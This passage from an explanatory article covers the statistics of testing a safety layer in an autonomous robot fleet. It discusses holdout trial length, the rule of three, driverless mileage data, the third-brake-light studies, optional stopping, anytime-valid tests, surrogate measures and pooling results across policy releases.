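The v2 trials take so long mainly because the layer prevents only 10% of incidents under v2, and the time needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. An even split would take 124 weeks at busy-season rates, which is longer than any busy season, and 149 weeks at quiet-season rates. The last column shows how many incidents the layer would have prevented in the holdout over the weeks in the second column. A smaller holdout makes the trial longer but leads to fewer of these incidents.

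With a 10% holdout, the precision of the estimate depends mostly on the smaller group's four incidents a week, and adding robots to the larger group hardly improves it. Similarly, Waymo says that in its comparison with human drivers, adding human miles beyond about 100 million barely narrows the uncertainty.

The third column allows for clustering. One robot with a loose wheel may have two incidents on the same morning, and the second adds little information about the layer. If half of all incidents come in such pairs, the variance of the incident count is 1.5 times its mean, and every window has to be 1.5 times as long.

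Policy updates usually end the window first. If the operator releases a new version every six weeks, a trial with an even split has a 71% chance of detecting the layer's effect under v1 but only about a 9% chance under v2. A typical six-week result for v2 would be consistent with anything from a 36% reduction in incidents to a 26% increase. Delaying v2 by another week and a half to finish v1's trial would lead to about 17 extra incidents, because v2 is safer.

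A significant result from such a short trial would also be misleading. To reach significance in six weeks under v2, the layer would have to appear to prevent at least 29% of incidents, nearly three times its true effect. About one significant result in 20 would wrongly show the layer increasing incidents.

### Zero incidents and the mileage argument

Serious injuries are so rare that a short window often contains none. If the true rate is *λ*, the chance of no events over an exposure *T* is *e* to the power −*λT*. That chance falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3, so after zero events the upper 95% limit on the rate is

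$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

Under the rule of three, if no events occur during a period, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about three. If the invented fleet runs for six weeks with the layer and nobody is seriously hurt, its true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries in 120,000 hours, or one every two weeks. Zero injuries are also weak evidence about the layer's effect unless the operator would have expected about three without it.

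*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used this reasoning to work out how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to demonstrate their safety. It started from the 2013 rates for human drivers, including 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
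| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test driving alone.

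Part of that argument no longer applies to Waymo, because its fleet has now driven more miles than any figure in the table for injuries and crashes. The fleet had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026, and the total through June was 271.3 million.

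For deaths, it falls just short of even the smallest figure, which applies only if no fatal crash occurs. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no reported fatal crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles over that period, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That limit is more than five times the human death rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, so the absence of fatal crashes was weak evidence about deaths.

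The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. If the human rate is accurate, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between roughly 85% and 99%. Kalra and Paddock's largest mileage figures are for proving a 20% improvement, and proving a difference this big takes far fewer miles.

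Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take about 55 years. But if the cars' true death rate is half that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 1.1 billion miles, which would take five to six years.

Small samples can mislead about single cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below the human rate overall but 4% above it in Austin, where there was little driving data. After 21 million miles in Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The two Austin figures cover different kinds of crash, so the larger sample may explain only part of the difference.

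At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have about 16 injury crashes in six weeks, and a serious one only about every 22 weeks. If Waymo tested a layer that prevents a fifth of injury crashes by leaving it off half the fleet, each half would have to drive about 530 million miles to detect the effect, which would take five years. The company's 271 million miles are enough to show that its cars crash less than people do, but not to detect this layer's contribution.

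### Effects that change after launch

The formula for the number of weeks needed assumes that the layer has the same effect throughout the trial. If the fleet operator installed it after a bad month, part of the improvement in the first weeks may be regression to the mean. Later, remote operators may become less watchful, and retrained policies may come to rely on the layer. A six-week trial of one version would end before any retraining. The Munich taxi trial collected accident data for three years, long enough to include many of the changes in drivers' habits.

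A trial can also miss a season. A layer that mistakes blowing leaves for small animals could do well in a summer trial but repeatedly stop robots on crossings in autumn. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall, so even 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

Wear can slowly reverse a safety layer's benefit. Suppose a new layer prevents 0.12 incidents per 1,000 hours under v2, but its frequent braking wears the brakes, which raises the incident rate by 0.01 per 1,000 hours each month. A three-month trial would show an average benefit of about 0.105, but the benefit would be gone a year after installation. Measuring stopping distances every month would reveal the wear sooner than counting incidents.

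Some harms are also recorded late. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining the police report, and marks the status as unknown if it publishes before the report arrives. The most recent weeks of any trial may therefore look safer than they were, and in a short trial those weeks are a large part of the data.

### The third brake light

American cars have a third brake light in the centre, usually above the other two. Engineers expected it to help the driver behind notice braking sooner, and in tests it shortened reaction times by about a tenth of a second. Trials in working fleets then produced impressive results. TR News (1989) describes the first, in which 2,100 taxis in and around Washington either kept their original lights or got one of three new lighting systems. A second trial used 5,400 telephone-company cars, and a third used New York taxis.

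The centre lamp could affect only crashes in which the struck car had been braking, which make up roughly two thirds of rear impacts. The Washington taxis with the lamp had about half as many of these crashes, and so 36% fewer rear impacts overall. NHTSA forecast a 33% reduction and required the lamp on new cars from model year 1986. Kahane and Hertz (1998), in *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps*, report the lamp's effect in the years that followed.

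| Data | Fall in rear impacts |
|---|---|
| Washington taxis | 36% |
| Telephone-company cars | 35% |
| New York taxis | 34% |
| National sample, summer 1986 | 15% |
| Eleven states, 1987 | 11.3% |
| Eight states, 1986 | 5.1% |
| Eight states, 1987 | 8.5% |
| Eight states, 1988 | 7.2% |
| Eight states, 1989–95 | 4.3% |

The last four rows are their own estimates, made by comparing rear impacts with other crashes. Later studies used this induced-exposure method for automatic braking. In Florida in 1987, for example, 1986 models had 7,161 rear impacts and 25,989 other crashes. The 1985 models, mostly without the lamp, had 6,773 and 22,959. The ratio of rear impacts to other crashes was 7% lower with the lamp.

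Comparing the 1986 cars with 1980 models instead made the lamp appear to increase rear impacts by 20%. As cars age, rear impacts make up a smaller share of their crashes, perhaps because the cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers. The eleven-state study had corrected for age as if its effect were the same every year, but the effect is weak in a car's first few years, so the correction was too strong. Kahane and Hertz think this explains most of the gap between 11.3% and 8.5%.

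The fall from 8.5% to 4.3% needs another explanation, because both figures come from the same states and the same method, and chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The most likely explanation is a novelty effect, in which drivers got used to the lamp and paid less attention to it as more cars had one. The low figure for 1986 does not fit a steady decline, but with Kahane and Hertz's more cautious margins of error it could be chance. Other data support a long-run effect of around 5%. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, found 5% fewer rear-end collisions in insurance claims from 1986 to 1991. Light trucks, which got the lamp in the 1990s, also had 5% fewer rear impacts.

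The drop from 35% to 8.5% is harder to explain. Participants in the fleet trials reported their own crashes, while the later studies used police records. The trials were also small. Cars with the lamp had only about a fifteenth as many rear impacts in them as the 1,571 in the summer 1986 study. Kahane and Hertz doubt that the difference in data could explain the whole decline, and chance probably doesn't explain most of it, because three trials had nearly the same result.

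Running the taxi trials for longer might not have helped. The lamp may have lost its effect because it became common, and a few thousand equipped vehicles among millions would have stayed unusual however long the trial lasted. A robot operator has the same problem in a city where several companies run robots. If its safety layer flashes a light before each stop, pedestrians may notice the light while only one fleet has it and ignore it once every fleet does. Withholding the layer from some of the first fleet's robots would not reveal this in advance.

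Kahane and Hertz estimated that the lamp would save $655 million a year in property damage for about $206 million in costs, so NHTSA's decision was still right even though the forecast was nearly eight times too high. The benefits of a safety layer that delays thousands of deliveries may not outweigh the harm by enough to absorb such a large error.

### Stopping at the first significant result

Operators often check a trial while it is running, and each extra check raises the risk of a false positive. If the layer has no effect, an operator who tests weekly at the 5% level for 50 weeks, stopping at the first significant result, would get a false positive about 32% of the time.

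Stopping early also exaggerates real effects, because only a large difference can be significant when there is little data. In an evenly split trial of v2 in the busy season, the layer's estimated reduction in incidents would have to be about 23% to reach significance in week 10. An operator who stopped then would report more than twice the true reduction of 10%.

Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, measured both problems in robot training. In Yu's system, an AI agent repeatedly retrains a robot policy, tests the result in simulation and keeps it if it seems better than the current one. The best version scored 63% in a 100-episode test but averaged 56.5% when Yu retested it over 1,200 episodes. Picking the highest of 27 scores from 100-episode tests would overstate the chosen policy's success rate by nearly ten percentage points on average.

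Yu then simulated 200,000 comparisons between two equally good policies, checking the results after every 100 episodes. An ordinary test at the 5% level falsely showed an improvement in 16.1% of the comparisons, and in about 18.5% when the simulated results varied in other ways.

Anytime-valid tests let an analyst check the results any number of times. One kind works like a series of bets against the claim that the layer does nothing. Suppose half the fleet has the layer and an equal half works in the same conditions without it. The analyst starts with an imaginary $1 and bets at even odds that the next incident will happen in the half without the layer. If the layer has no effect, each incident is equally likely to happen in either half, so the analyst can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The analyst can therefore check after every incident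 and conclude that the layer works if the money reaches $20.

Suppose the analyst bets as if the layer prevents 30% of incidents. Each incident without the layer multiplies the money by 1.18, and each one with the layer multiplies it by 0.82. Over 7.5 weeks under v1, the expected 150 incidents without the layer and 105 with it would turn $1 into about $54. If the same 255 incidents were split evenly, the $1 would shrink to less than two cents.

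The same bets would lose money on average under v2, because they assume too large an effect. Analysts therefore spread the money over several possible effects, which makes the test slower than betting only on the correct one. Analysts can safely check an anytime-valid test repeatedly, but even bets on exactly the right effect would take about 95 weeks on average to show that the layer prevents 10% of incidents.

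In Yu's simulations, two anytime-valid tests each declared a false improvement in less than 1% of cases. One detected a real improvement of 8 percentage points in 61% of cases, and the other in 86%. The tests worked because both policies started each episode from the same conditions. When each policy's results also shifted for reasons specific to that policy, the tests that treated every episode as separate evidence declared false improvements in 11.8% to 50.5% of cases.

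The study used no physical robots, but the same failure could easily occur in a fleet. If one depot has the safety layer and another does not, a street festival near the second makes incidents more likely there, even if the layer does nothing. The extra incidents then look like evidence that the layer works, and checking more often does not correct this. Randomising robots within each depot exposes those with and without the layer to the same conditions, as long as the robots do not affect one another.

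### Near misses and hard braking

Surrogate measures seem to offer a way out of the long wait. If near misses were 100 times as common as incidents and the layer reduced both by 10%, the 124-week trial would take about nine days. The difficulty is whether both really change together. With *S* for the number of surrogate events and *p* for the share of them that end in an incident,

$$\frac{\text{incidents}_{\text{on}}}{\text{incidents}_{\text{off}}}=\frac{S_{\text{on}}}{S_{\text{off}}}\times\frac{p_{\text{on}}}{p_{\text{off}}}$$

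for robots that run equal hours, if every incident starts with a surrogate event. The surrogate gives the right answer only if the layer leaves *p* unchanged.

A layer that brakes hard changes *p*. Suppose v2 without the layer brakes hard 2,000 times a week in the quiet season and has 20 incidents, or one per 100 hard stops. With the layer, it brakes hard 3,000 times a week and has 18 incidents, or one per 167. The layer prevents 10% of incidents, but someone counting only hard stops would conclude that it made the fleet 50% more dangerous. The extra stops are mostly precautions, which are less likely to end in a collision than a last-moment stop by the policy.

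Near-miss counts can instead overstate the layer's benefit. If the operator defines a near miss as passing within half a metre of a person, and the layer keeps every robot at least that far away, near misses will almost disappear, but cyclists may still run into robots that stop suddenly in front of them.

Crashes in which another vehicle hits the robot from behind should therefore be counted separately. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Measuring only how well the cars avoid hitting the vehicle in front would therefore overstate their advantage in rear-end crashes generally. The figures do not show that hard braking caused crashes, since both rates were lower than those of human drivers.

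Even the number of minor crashes is an unreliable guide to the number of serious ones. Teoh and colleagues read company reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only about 22% of them to the police. The share was 33% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, so with equal numbers of crashes, Phoenix would have had about two and a half times as many police-reportable ones. Fewer crashes also may not mean fewer deaths. The third brake light prevented rear impacts but had little or no effect on fatal ones.

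A surrogate is most useful when it is close to the injury in the chain of events and the safety layer cannot change it without also changing the danger. Contacts with people above a certain speed are better than hard stops in both respects, though they are rarer. An operator can test a proposed surrogate by checking whether several earlier fleet changes that reduced it also reduced incidents. Until the surrogate passes this test, a sudden rise in near misses is worth investigating, but a fall is weak justification for ending a trial.

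### The cost of waiting and of pooling

A longer holdout is the most direct remedy, but it means extra incidents among the robots without the layer. Pooling data across policy versions avoids the need to freeze the policy. About 21 six-week releases would provide the 124 weeks of data needed for v2's 10% effect, if the layer prevents 10% of incidents under every release. But suppose the layer prevented 30% of incidents under half of the releases and caused 10% more under the others. The pooled result would still be a 10% reduction, and the operator might never notice that the layer was harmful under half of the releases.

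Pooling releases requires a holdout in each one, because more data cannot separate changes that always happen together. When NHTSA later studied LED brake lights, it compared 17 car models that had switched to them, but every model had also changed its rear-light arrangement or had a wider redesign at the same time.

A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling everything and analysing each version alone. It assumes that the layer's effects under different versions vary around an average, and pulls each version's estimate towards that average. On the logarithmic scale, the weight on a version's own data is

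$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

where *τ* is the typical variation between versions and *s* is the standard error of that version's estimate. The empirical Bayes correction for speed-camera sites used the same principle.

After six weeks of an even split under v2, *s* is about 0.17. If *τ* is 0.10, the weight is only about a quarter. Suppose the layer prevents 10% of incidents on average, but the raw estimate for v7 is that the layer causes 15% more. The model would estimate a 4% reduction for v7. That is sensible if the raw v7 result was due to chance, but it could delay the discovery of a version with which the layer really is dangerous. The operator also needs many releases to estimate *τ*, because with only three or four the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

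An operator who cannot wait or pool data can ask a narrower question. Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests, which check that something is no more than a chosen amount worse than the alternative. In the busy season under v2, an evenly split trial would take about 13 weeks to show, with 80% power and a one-sided 5% test, that the layer does not raise incidents by more than 20%. That result may be enough to justify leaving the layer on while the trial continues, but the operator would still not know whether the layer prevents any incidents.
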